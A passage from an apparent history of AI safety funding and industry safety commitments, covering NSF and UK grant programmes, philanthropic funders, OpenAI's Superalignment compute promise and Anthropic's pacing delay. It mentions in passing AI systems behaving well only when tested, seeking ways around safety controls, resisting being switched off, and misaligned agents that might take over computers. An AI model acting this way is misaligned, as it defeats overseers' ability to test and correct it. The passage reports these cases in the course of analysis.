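NSF was the funder Dietterich had hoped for in 2014. It supports much of American academic computer science and does not depend on any single fortune. In February 2023 it opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program (2023) offered $20 million over two budget years. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make about 18 grants averaging $1.1 million each, roughly seven times the average for an FLI research project. One of these grants could fund a doctoral student through nearly all of a PhD.

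Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and back the claim with a proof or experiments. For a self-driving car, a team might claim that the car will brake for any pedestrian within a given distance if the camera is clean, then test this in a simulator and on a small vehicle. NSF also wanted ways to cope with "unknown unknowns", the subject of Dietterich's FLI project, and it named a problem very close to alignment, systems that are "competently achieving unintended objectives".

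NSF announced the first awards from its AI safety programme, worth $10.9 million, and told the research community that it considered safety paramount. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the programme's planned total. NSF's involvement probably helped the subject's legitimacy, but because a private donor paid for part of the programme, it is weaker evidence that the government had adopted the subject.

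The programme had two application deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF now lists it as archived. NSF had planned it for two budget years and it ended on schedule, so politics does not seem to have been the cause. Four-year projects from the last round can continue until about 2028, but a professor who wants to start a new one in 2026 has to apply somewhere else.

In 2020 NSF selected seven national AI research institutes for a larger programme, and they shared the $140 million that AAAI later cited as a model. One of them, which applied AI to weather forecasting under the meteorologist Amy McGovern, failed to win renewal. Riddle (2025), in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*, reported that the Trump administration had cut off its money. FedScoop could not establish why NSF had declined to renew it, and an NSF spokesperson said that the agency remained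 committed to AI research. The institute still depended on its first grant after five years, and Tissot, one of its researchers, said that a programme that trained students from around the country was "being cut quite a bit".

General science budgets have also become less secure. NSF cut hundreds of programmes by up to 30% in 2026, according to Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets by up to 30%*, and a memo told staff not to inform affected researchers. Unnamed sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion initiative for independent research teams. The safety programme may still get a successor. Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, describes plans by NSF and DARPA for AI Forge, which would cover interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The agencies were still collecting comments on it in the summer of 2026.

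### What AAAI asked governments for

AAAI had asked for something like NSF's programme in its 2018 submission to the US government, which had invited comments while revising its national plan for AI research. AAAI's president and past president wrote the submission with the society's government relations committee and sent it in the organisation's name, so it is better evidence of AAAI's official position than the open letters its presidents signed as individuals.

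AAAI called research on safer AI methods urgent and asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". Its researchers would learn from engineers in other fields, because losing control of an AI system was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". They would also develop AI that monitors other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and shuts them down. AAAI was particularly worried about speed and scale. It pointed to financial trading, where programs already acted faster than anyone could supervise, and suggested that the government consider limits on automated decisions in some settings.

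In the same passage, AAAI told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, and that nobody should curtail AI research because of "false perceptions of threat". AAAI was asking for safety research in the broad sense while rejecting the main reason for the narrow kind. Its comparison with other autonomous systems works well for cars and factory robots, but less well for an AI system that can plan, because such a system could look for ways around its safety controls.

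Safety had a smaller place in AAAI's submission of March 2025. AAAI made five specific requests under the heading of fundamental research: annual increases in federal spending, a shared national computing resource, a national award, graduate fellowships, and partnerships between universities and industry. None of them mentions safety. AAAI asked for a larger AI Safety Institute under the heading of security standards. It also said there, in general terms, that all agencies should support work on safe systems, but proposed no programme or sum for this work.

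The change partly reflects what the government had asked. The 2018 consultation followed a plan with a chapter on the safety and security of AI, while the 2025 one followed a presidential order to remove barriers to American leadership. AAAI may have judged that a request for standards was more likely to succeed. It still had little success, because in June 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AAAI made its most explicit request for a safety research programme four years before ChatGPT, when it was also telling the government not to worry about superintelligence.

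### Britain's Alignment Project and company money

Britain has gone further than the United States in funding alignment research under that name. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners had raised the total to £27 million by the first awards in early 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects are spread over eight countries. They receive an average of about £450,000 each.

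Much of this research is foundational. At Stanford, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study optimisers, the procedures that adjust the numbers inside a neural network during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, in the hope that engineers could steer training towards safer solutions. Economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of incentives to work out what an AI system should remember and forget about its users.

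The project also offers up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation through which Canada contributes up to $1 million. The credits let a mathematician's group run experiments that a university could not afford, but the group will need more when the project ends. The institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. Young researchers will not be able to plan a career around the programme until it has run several more rounds.

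OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that companies are better placed to do research that needs both advanced models and computing power, while outsiders can try theories that don't fit any company's plans. Some of these theories may matter if today's methods stop working. OpenAI had no say in which projects won funding.

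Companies had paid outside researchers before. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, announced an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million. That December, OpenAI offered another $10 million in grants, partly with Eric Schmidt's money, for research on controlling superhuman systems. These are useful amounts for academics, and each is about as large as Musk's original pledge. But outside researchers have no contract that prevents a company from ending its funding at any time.

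### Money promised and money awarded

The sums that companies and their founders have promised are far larger. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity.

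Very little of this may reach safety researchers outside the company. Anthropic said that its safety and interpretability research would stay inside the company, while the fund would make other kinds of giving possible, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but said it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

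Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the work on "AI resilience" at the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns 26% of OpenAI. This work covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising over $130 million in grants for it, but he did not say how much was for model safety. He also wrote that OpenAI's early staff had thought technical alignment was the main problem to solve, and that the foundation now saw it as one part of a larger task.

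| Funder | Pledged or expected | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 for safety, security and field-building | $351 million in 2025; $352 million in August 2026 alone |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026 | Over $60 million in 2025; about $177 million in the first half of 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | About $35 million in 2025 |
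| OpenAI Foundation | Over $1 billion within a year for all its programmes; $25 billion later for AI resilience and medicine | Over $130 million in resilience grants, not yet final in Zaremba's account |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | No safety grants announced |
| Alignment Project | A second round in 2026 | Over £27 million |
| NSF's safety programme | $20 million for 2023–24 | $10.9 million in the first round |

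The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, is the source of the figures for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses. Its 2026 estimate for Longview, for instance, is double the growth in the total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026.

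Even the money in the last column has not all been spent. Funders count a grant when they commit it, so Redwood's $70 million may appear in a single year's total although Redwood will spend it over two. Resolution can be sure of only $108 million of its $160 million, and the rest depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Researchers will therefore spend much less in 2026 than funders commit, and a sharp fall in new commitments in 2027 might not show up in jobs until 2028 or 2029.

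### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, made the most ambitious proposal for permanent funding. It called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio wrote it with 24 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Sheila McIlraith of AI100. The paper estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. It argued that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own while nobody knew how to make such systems reliably honest or how to check them for dangerous abilities.

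The proposal would solve the problem of the three-year grant, because safety research would receive a fixed share of a budget every year. That funding would also grow with the rest of the field. The proposal makes clear that the money would come out of the rest of the budget, whereas the AI Impacts survey question let researchers favour more safety research without giving anything up.

The proposal would require a large jump in funding. NSF has put its spending on AI research at more than $700 million a year. A third of that is over $230 million, whereas its safety programme received about $10 million a year. Nobody could find enough qualified people to spend the difference well within a year or two. The proposal is also broad, covering robustness, interpretability, ethics and extreme risks, so a company that counted all its work on making chatbots more accurate might claim to have reached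 a third already. Bengio and his co-authors did not derive the fraction from an estimate of what the research would cost, so it is best read as a statement that safety should be comparable in importance to capabilities. No large company or government appears to have adopted it.

### Whether companies should pay for it

Some people think the public should not have to pay for safety research at all. They argue that companies create the risks, will collect most of the profits, and have the models that researchers need. We expect drug manufacturers to pay for trials of their own drugs, and it seems odd to ask taxpayers or charities to make a trillion-dollar company's product safe.

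A drug manufacturer pays for its own trials, but a regulator decides what they must show and can refuse to approve the drug. No regulator plays this role when an AI company pays for safety research voluntarily, so the company can choose questions with convenient answers or stop paying in a bad year. OpenAI argues for supporting outside researchers on the grounds that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that companies don't have an advantage in every kind of research.

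The Alignment Project offers a compromise in which companies contribute and a public body chooses the projects. A compulsory levy would go further, because companies could not withdraw. But it would still need a government willing to spend the proceeds on research, and the recent history of NSF is not encouraging.

### Whether reliability research already covers the need

Another argument against special funding is that engineers already have a commercial incentive to make AI reliable, since customers will not buy a car that hits pedestrians or keep paying for a chatbot that invents facts. If losing control of AI is just another engineering failure, as AAAI suggested in 2018, ordinary research should deal with it in time.

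This is true of failures that customers notice, but it is less convincing for failures that are rare or that stay hidden until a system is powerful. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will please customers, and the company may have little commercial reason to look further. NSF evidently saw a difference, since it refused proposals that improved safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy. In practice, safety research is hard to separate from work on performance, and Dietterich's method for detecting unfamiliar objects would have been useful for both.

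*Expert Survey* gives some idea of what research short or small grants leave out. Its specialists also judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress in each area of research. They rated eight areas as very important but unlikely to advance much with that funding. Some concern security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that define it) from theft, which companies have commercial reasons to pay for. Others concern what happens inside a model, including how it reasons and how to uncover what it has learned. These have no obvious customer and probably need large programmes that last for many years. Only a handful of specialists rated each area, so the list is a rough guide, but it suggests that ordinary product research does not cover everything.

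### A few donors

According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to a little over half in 2026, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing fast. The totals count some money twice because Coefficient also gives to other funders on the list.

Because funding is so concentrated, a researcher whose idea does not appeal to Coefficient has few other places to ask for $10 million. Coefficient has sped up its decisions by involving fewer people, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This greatly helps applicants who are used to waiting nine months, but it also means that two people can decide whether a line of research goes ahead.

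Relying on a few donors can also damage the field's standing. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys objected to the organisation's links with effective altruism, the movement from which much of this money comes. Olson reports that the Trump White House has since sharply criticised the movement. Researchers who take the money may have to defend the donors' views on animal welfare or future generations. But these donors funded safety research when almost nobody else would, so fewer of them would have meant less research.

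A newer worry is that the donors' wealth depends on the companies that their grantees study. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to examine the attack on Hugging Face, relies largely on Coefficient for funding.

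Stan's point is a good one, though it has two sides. When AI companies are doing well, their systems are probably becoming more powerful, and the field needs more money for safety. A fall in their share prices might come with a slowdown in AI, but it could also follow a serious accident, and then funding would shrink just as people wanted to know what had gone wrong. A critic who damages an AI company may also be reducing their own future funding, though nobody has shown that this has influenced Redwood or anyone else. Money from governments, or from industries unrelated to AI, would reduce the temptation to hold back criticism.

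### Money or people

Several large funders now believe money is no longer the main constraint. Coefficient Giving wrote that there were "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that it was limited mainly by its own staff time. The OpenAI Foundation had two full-time grantmakers for an expected $250 million, by the bulletin's estimate. Manifund also thought good opportunities were lacking, though it was raising money for a programme to find them.

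The Alignment Project turned down more than nine out of ten applicants, but for most of them a shortage of money probably wasn't the reason. The institute had set aside about 700 on grounds such as feasibility and the strength of the team before the full proposal stage. It funded 60 of the 101 applicants who reached that stage, so unlimited money might have added up to 41 projects from the shortlist. Money was still the limit for some good applicants, since OpenAI said that its contribution would pay for more projects that had already passed review.

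*Expert Survey* reports shortages of both funding and grantmakers. An established researcher who wants to start an organisation can now raise millions within weeks, while a university professor with a good but unfashionable idea may still struggle to pay one student. Grantmakers with too little time will prefer one large grant to a hundred small ones, so small projects can go without money even when total funding is growing quickly.

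The shortage of people is also partly the result of earlier shortages of money. In 2018, when the longest of FLI's first grants were ending, few professors could offer a new doctoral student a safety project with secure funding. A student who started then would have finished between 2022 and 2024 and could be leading a research group now. Students whose doctorates are funded in 2026 will not graduate before about 2030. Coefficient thinks that may be too late, so it is encouraging its grantees to pay higher salaries and trying to persuade employees of the leading AI companies to leave and start their own safety projects.

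## What industry leaders said and what their companies did

A company's chief executive can set a research priority by moving staff and computing power to it, while a professional society can only recommend one. This makes it easier to compare what company leaders say about risk with what they do.

### Early promises

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for AI, but it never named the members. DeepMind's three founders and researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in January 2015. In February Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone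 other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, when Musk sued Altman.

In December 2015, Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI, a non-profit meant to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Lashinsky (2015) reported in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* that the backers planned to pay for non-commercial research that could be widely shared. They said they would spend up to $1 billion, slowly at first, but by OpenAI's later account Musk donated under $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to pay for computing power, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

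Altman described the danger before he had an AI company to promote, which counts against the idea that he invented it as advertising. But he was already treating AI development as a race, and he was writing to a potential donor whose fears he knew.

### The executives who signed in 2023 and those who did not

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement of May 2023 while their companies built more capable models. Altman argued that releasing systems gradually gives society time to adapt and shows developers what goes wrong. That October, Hassabis told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

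Amodei (2026) gave the fullest defence of doing both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that one careful developer staying out would not stop it from being built, because several companies and countries can build it. A careful developer at the front of the field can publish safety methods and make rivals copy its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually then become much more interested in that practice.

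Amodei did not want a pause in 2023. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Musk signed the pause letter about two weeks after he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. The company later built some of the largest computing clusters in the world.

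No leaders of Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, signed the extinction statement, and he had long disliked such warnings. In 2017 he called people who promote doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and he later argued that openly released models are safer because many outsiders can examine them. In July 2025, however, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this. Huang thought developers should work in the open if they wanted people to trust that AI was safe.

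These positions fit the companies' businesses. Meta gave its models away, Nvidia benefits when more companies train models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they keep closed. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it limits how much anyone can learn from an executive making them.

### OpenAI's promised fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team and gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was unusually specific for a company commitment on safety, and computing power was what academic safety researchers most lacked.

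The wording of OpenAI's promise allowed the company to keep it while giving the team much less than 20% of its computing power. Quartz reported one source's complaint that nobody had settled whether the team would get 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. The difference is large because AI companies' computing power grows so fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. Under the smaller reading, the team would get 5 units a year, or 20 in total. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth year. Over the four years, the team would get only 1.3% of the computing power OpenAI used.

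OpenAI apparently did not keep even that promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the computing power. The team instead received much less through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power (TweakTown, *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI*).

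The team did produce research. In its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled training examples for GPT-4, making many mistakes. This imitated a future in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. GPT-4 learned to do better than the weaker model, and with some help from the researchers it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was still short of its full ability.

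Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. The company presented this as integrating safety more deeply across its research. This can be sensible, since a separate team may have little influence on the people training the models, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much safety research is going on.

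Fortune (2024) named eight more people who left OpenAI that summer, including the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, who had led the weak-supervisor experiment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very capable AI remained. In October, Fortune (2024) reported further departures and said that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI.

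Safety research as a whole lost less than OpenAI did, because Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company whose stated aim is safe superintelligence. But the case shows that a company's public commitment offers little assurance when nobody outside the company can enforce it. A four-year grant from a government agency would at least have given Leike a contract.

### How much of the companies' research is about safety

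No leading AI company appears to publish regular figures for the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety research, so outsiders mostly count papers instead. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities.

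This broad category includes alignment and model testing, but also problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. It therefore can't be compared directly with the estimate by Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors that 1–3% of all AI publications concern safety. Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and gave less attention to bias.

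Companies' published papers probably overstate how much of their effort goes to safety. A company has good reasons to publish a method for making models honest, because rivals' failures can damage the whole industry. It also has good reasons to keep a more efficient training method secret. Suppose a company employs 900 researchers to improve its models and 100 to make them safer. If each group publishes 50 papers, half of the company's papers are about safety, but only a tenth of its researchers work on it.

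The newest staff figure comes from Anthropic. Amodei announced in November 2026 that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). They came from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Anthropic itself decided which projects counted as safety. The figure is more informative than a paper count because these employees had been making the models more capable, and moving them meant giving up some of that work. How much Anthropic gave up depends on how many people stayed in their previous roles.

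### Slowing down in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that summer changed what executives were willing to say. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare. In May 2025 he had told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

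In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet. Anthropic had already made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

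On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment first. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wanted a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

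The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave these median results:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI automates its own development | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
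| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The first figure is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. While the computers wait, its scientists can keep improving the training method, and some of that progress will make up for the late start. Lifland thought the model somewhat underestimated the delay, and the forecasts are very uncertain.

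Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks gives up nearly half of it, while its rivals continue and the world gets dangerous AI at almost the same time. Lifland's estimate also doesn't cover the improvements in security and alignment that Anthropic hoped to make before training, which were the stated purpose of the delay.

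Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought the 14-day wait was almost worthless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposed, optimistically, that the most dangerous stretch would last six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

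### The White House Accord

Leaders who had disagreed about AI's risks for years signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as signatories. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text left open whether its steps should later become law.

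It had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| The end of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a roadmap with dates for technical safety controls |
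| The end of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

Stan pointed out that all of this is voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The commitments concern oversight much more than research. A team that monitors model safety might check whether staff ran the required tests without studying why a model behaves badly. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had safety teams for years, so the first commitment may change nothing there. The roadmap could lead to research if a company admits that it lacks a control it needs. But unlike OpenAI's 2023 promise, the published commitments give no figure for budget, staff or share of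 computing power.

The outside auditor could make more difference. If auditors can see how a company divides its chips and staff, and can publish what they find, the public would learn sooner about a broken promise like OpenAI's. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays, and who reports only to its board, would be much less useful to anyone outside the company.

### Advertising or sincere concern

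One common explanation is that executives warn about AI's dangers because the warnings help them sell it. A company that warns its product could overpower humanity is also telling customers and investors that the product is extremely powerful. Warnings may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. When more than 1,100 employees asked the US government in July to help pace AI, critics accused them of seeking such rules and of virtue signalling, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

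Altman's record gives the critics some support. In 2023 he proposed that a government agency license powerful models, and two years later he opposed mandatory approval before release. Anthropic's delay, announced less than two weeks after the company listed its shares, does not seem to have hurt investors. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) cited a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the caution or thought the delay too short to matter. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but a critic can fairly say the announcement hurt Anthropic less than Amodei implied.

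The other explanation is that executives mean what they say but fear losing to competitors. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Executives in this position would warn about AI, keep building it and ask the government to restrain everyone at once, which is roughly what Altman and Amodei have done.

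This explanation is a little too convenient, because an executive can use it to excuse almost anything. It also became less convincing in November, when Anthropic waited six weeks on its own. If a company can do that, competition restricts it less than its leaders have suggested. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, doubted that the Race to the Top makes up for the race to build more powerful AI. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at some disadvantage, and sometimes does not.

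Both explanations also treat a company as if it had one motive. The people at OpenAI who asked for a fifth of the computing power seem to have been sincere, since two of them resigned. Others there decided that the chips would be more useful elsewhere. The executives who approved the original announcement may also have believed in it until they had to choose between the team and a product.

The positions companies take on particular laws reveal more than their general warnings. A company that wanted rules mainly for its own protection would ask Congress for one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies from lawsuits. In his November essay, Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, and he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. This is fairly good evidence of sincerity,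 though the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's lobbyists argued for the same terms once a bill had a chance of passing.

Internal records would be better evidence still. A company's quarterly computing budgets would show whether safety teams get the computing power executives promise, and whether their share falls when a rival releases a better model. Competition is probably to blame if the share falls only then, but if it stays low even when the company is comfortably ahead, the executives' warnings look more like advertising. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so they may be able to check some of this there, including whether the 100 employees stay in their new jobs.

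A binding limit on every company would be the hardest test of executives' sincerity, because they could no longer use competition as an excuse. An executive who has long said that nobody can slow down alone would have little reason to oppose a well-designed law that slowed everyone down, if it also dealt with competitors abroad. Amodei has said that the government should be able to block the training and release of dangerous models. China is the main difficulty, and American executives could cite it sincerely or as a new excuse.

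## Conferences, prizes and the dispute over what counts as safety research

A new subject usually takes years to become an ordinary part of a science. It often starts with a workshop, a day of talks attached to a large conference. Workshop organisers tend to review papers lightly, so people can present unfinished work and find out who else is interested. If enough of them come back, the conference may open a track for the subject, with its own call for papers and specialist reviewers.

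Whether a safety paper is accepted depends heavily on who reviews it. Suppose a doctoral student shows that a robot trained in a certain way will sometimes keep people from switching it off. A reviewer who works on route planning may reject the paper because it doesn't improve any benchmark, while a reviewer who knows the subject will ask whether the experiment was sound. A paper at a main conference helps the student get a university post, and a professor can review other people's papers and train more students. Prizes and a separate society usually come later.

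AI safety research has gone through most of these steps since 2015, but researchers still disagree about which work belongs to it.

### The Phoenix workshop and Dietterich's address

AAAI's 2015 conference included a full-day workshop on the ethical and social effects of AI, and a second followed in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) invited papers on subjects including "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" and safeguards within AI research. AAAI used the same title for the workshop, but the institute later called it "AI, Ethics, and Safety".

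*Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) lists seven morning talks, including one on "quantilizers", a proposal for making AI systems less extreme. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score, so if the score is wrong somewhere, the optimiser is likely to exploit the mistake. A quantilizer starts from the actions a person might plausibly take and picks one at random from, say, the best-scoring 10%. This reduces performance somewhat but limits the danger. If people would do something disastrous once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer will do it at most ten times as often, or once in 1,000.

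Toby Walsh, who chaired the workshop and later criticised Etzioni's poll, gave the most disputed talk. *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016) reported that Walsh expected superintelligent systems but doubted they would cause an intelligence explosion. He suggested the gains might shrink with each generation. If the first improvement is worth 1 point and each later one half as much as the one before, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) never exceeds 2.

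Walsh's argument is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement must lead to an intelligence explosion. But it doesn't show where the limit lies, and a system could stop improving far above human level. Several people in the audience argued with him. Max Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that Walsh was saying an explosion might not happen and the audience was saying it might, which were "two perfectly consistent viewpoints".

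In the afternoon, 11 winners of FLI grants presented their research. Fuxin Li, for example, explained how someone could alter an image too slightly for people to notice and still make a recognition system misidentify it. Dietterich joined the closing panel with Nate Soares of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy, according to Conn. (AAAI's own report names a largely different panel, without Dietterich, but FLI published photographs.)

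Dietterich gave his presidential address the next day, as Conn (2016), in *X-risk News of the Week*, reported. In the published version, Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, based his case on uses of AI in which mistakes could kill people or cause a financial disaster: cars, surgery, share trading, power grids and weapons. He wanted systems that could withstand five kinds of trouble:

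- mistakes by their operators
- badly specified goals
- cyberattacks
- errors in their models of the world
- things their models leave out altogether

He called a badly specified goal a particularly serious form of human error, but spent most of the address on the last two items.

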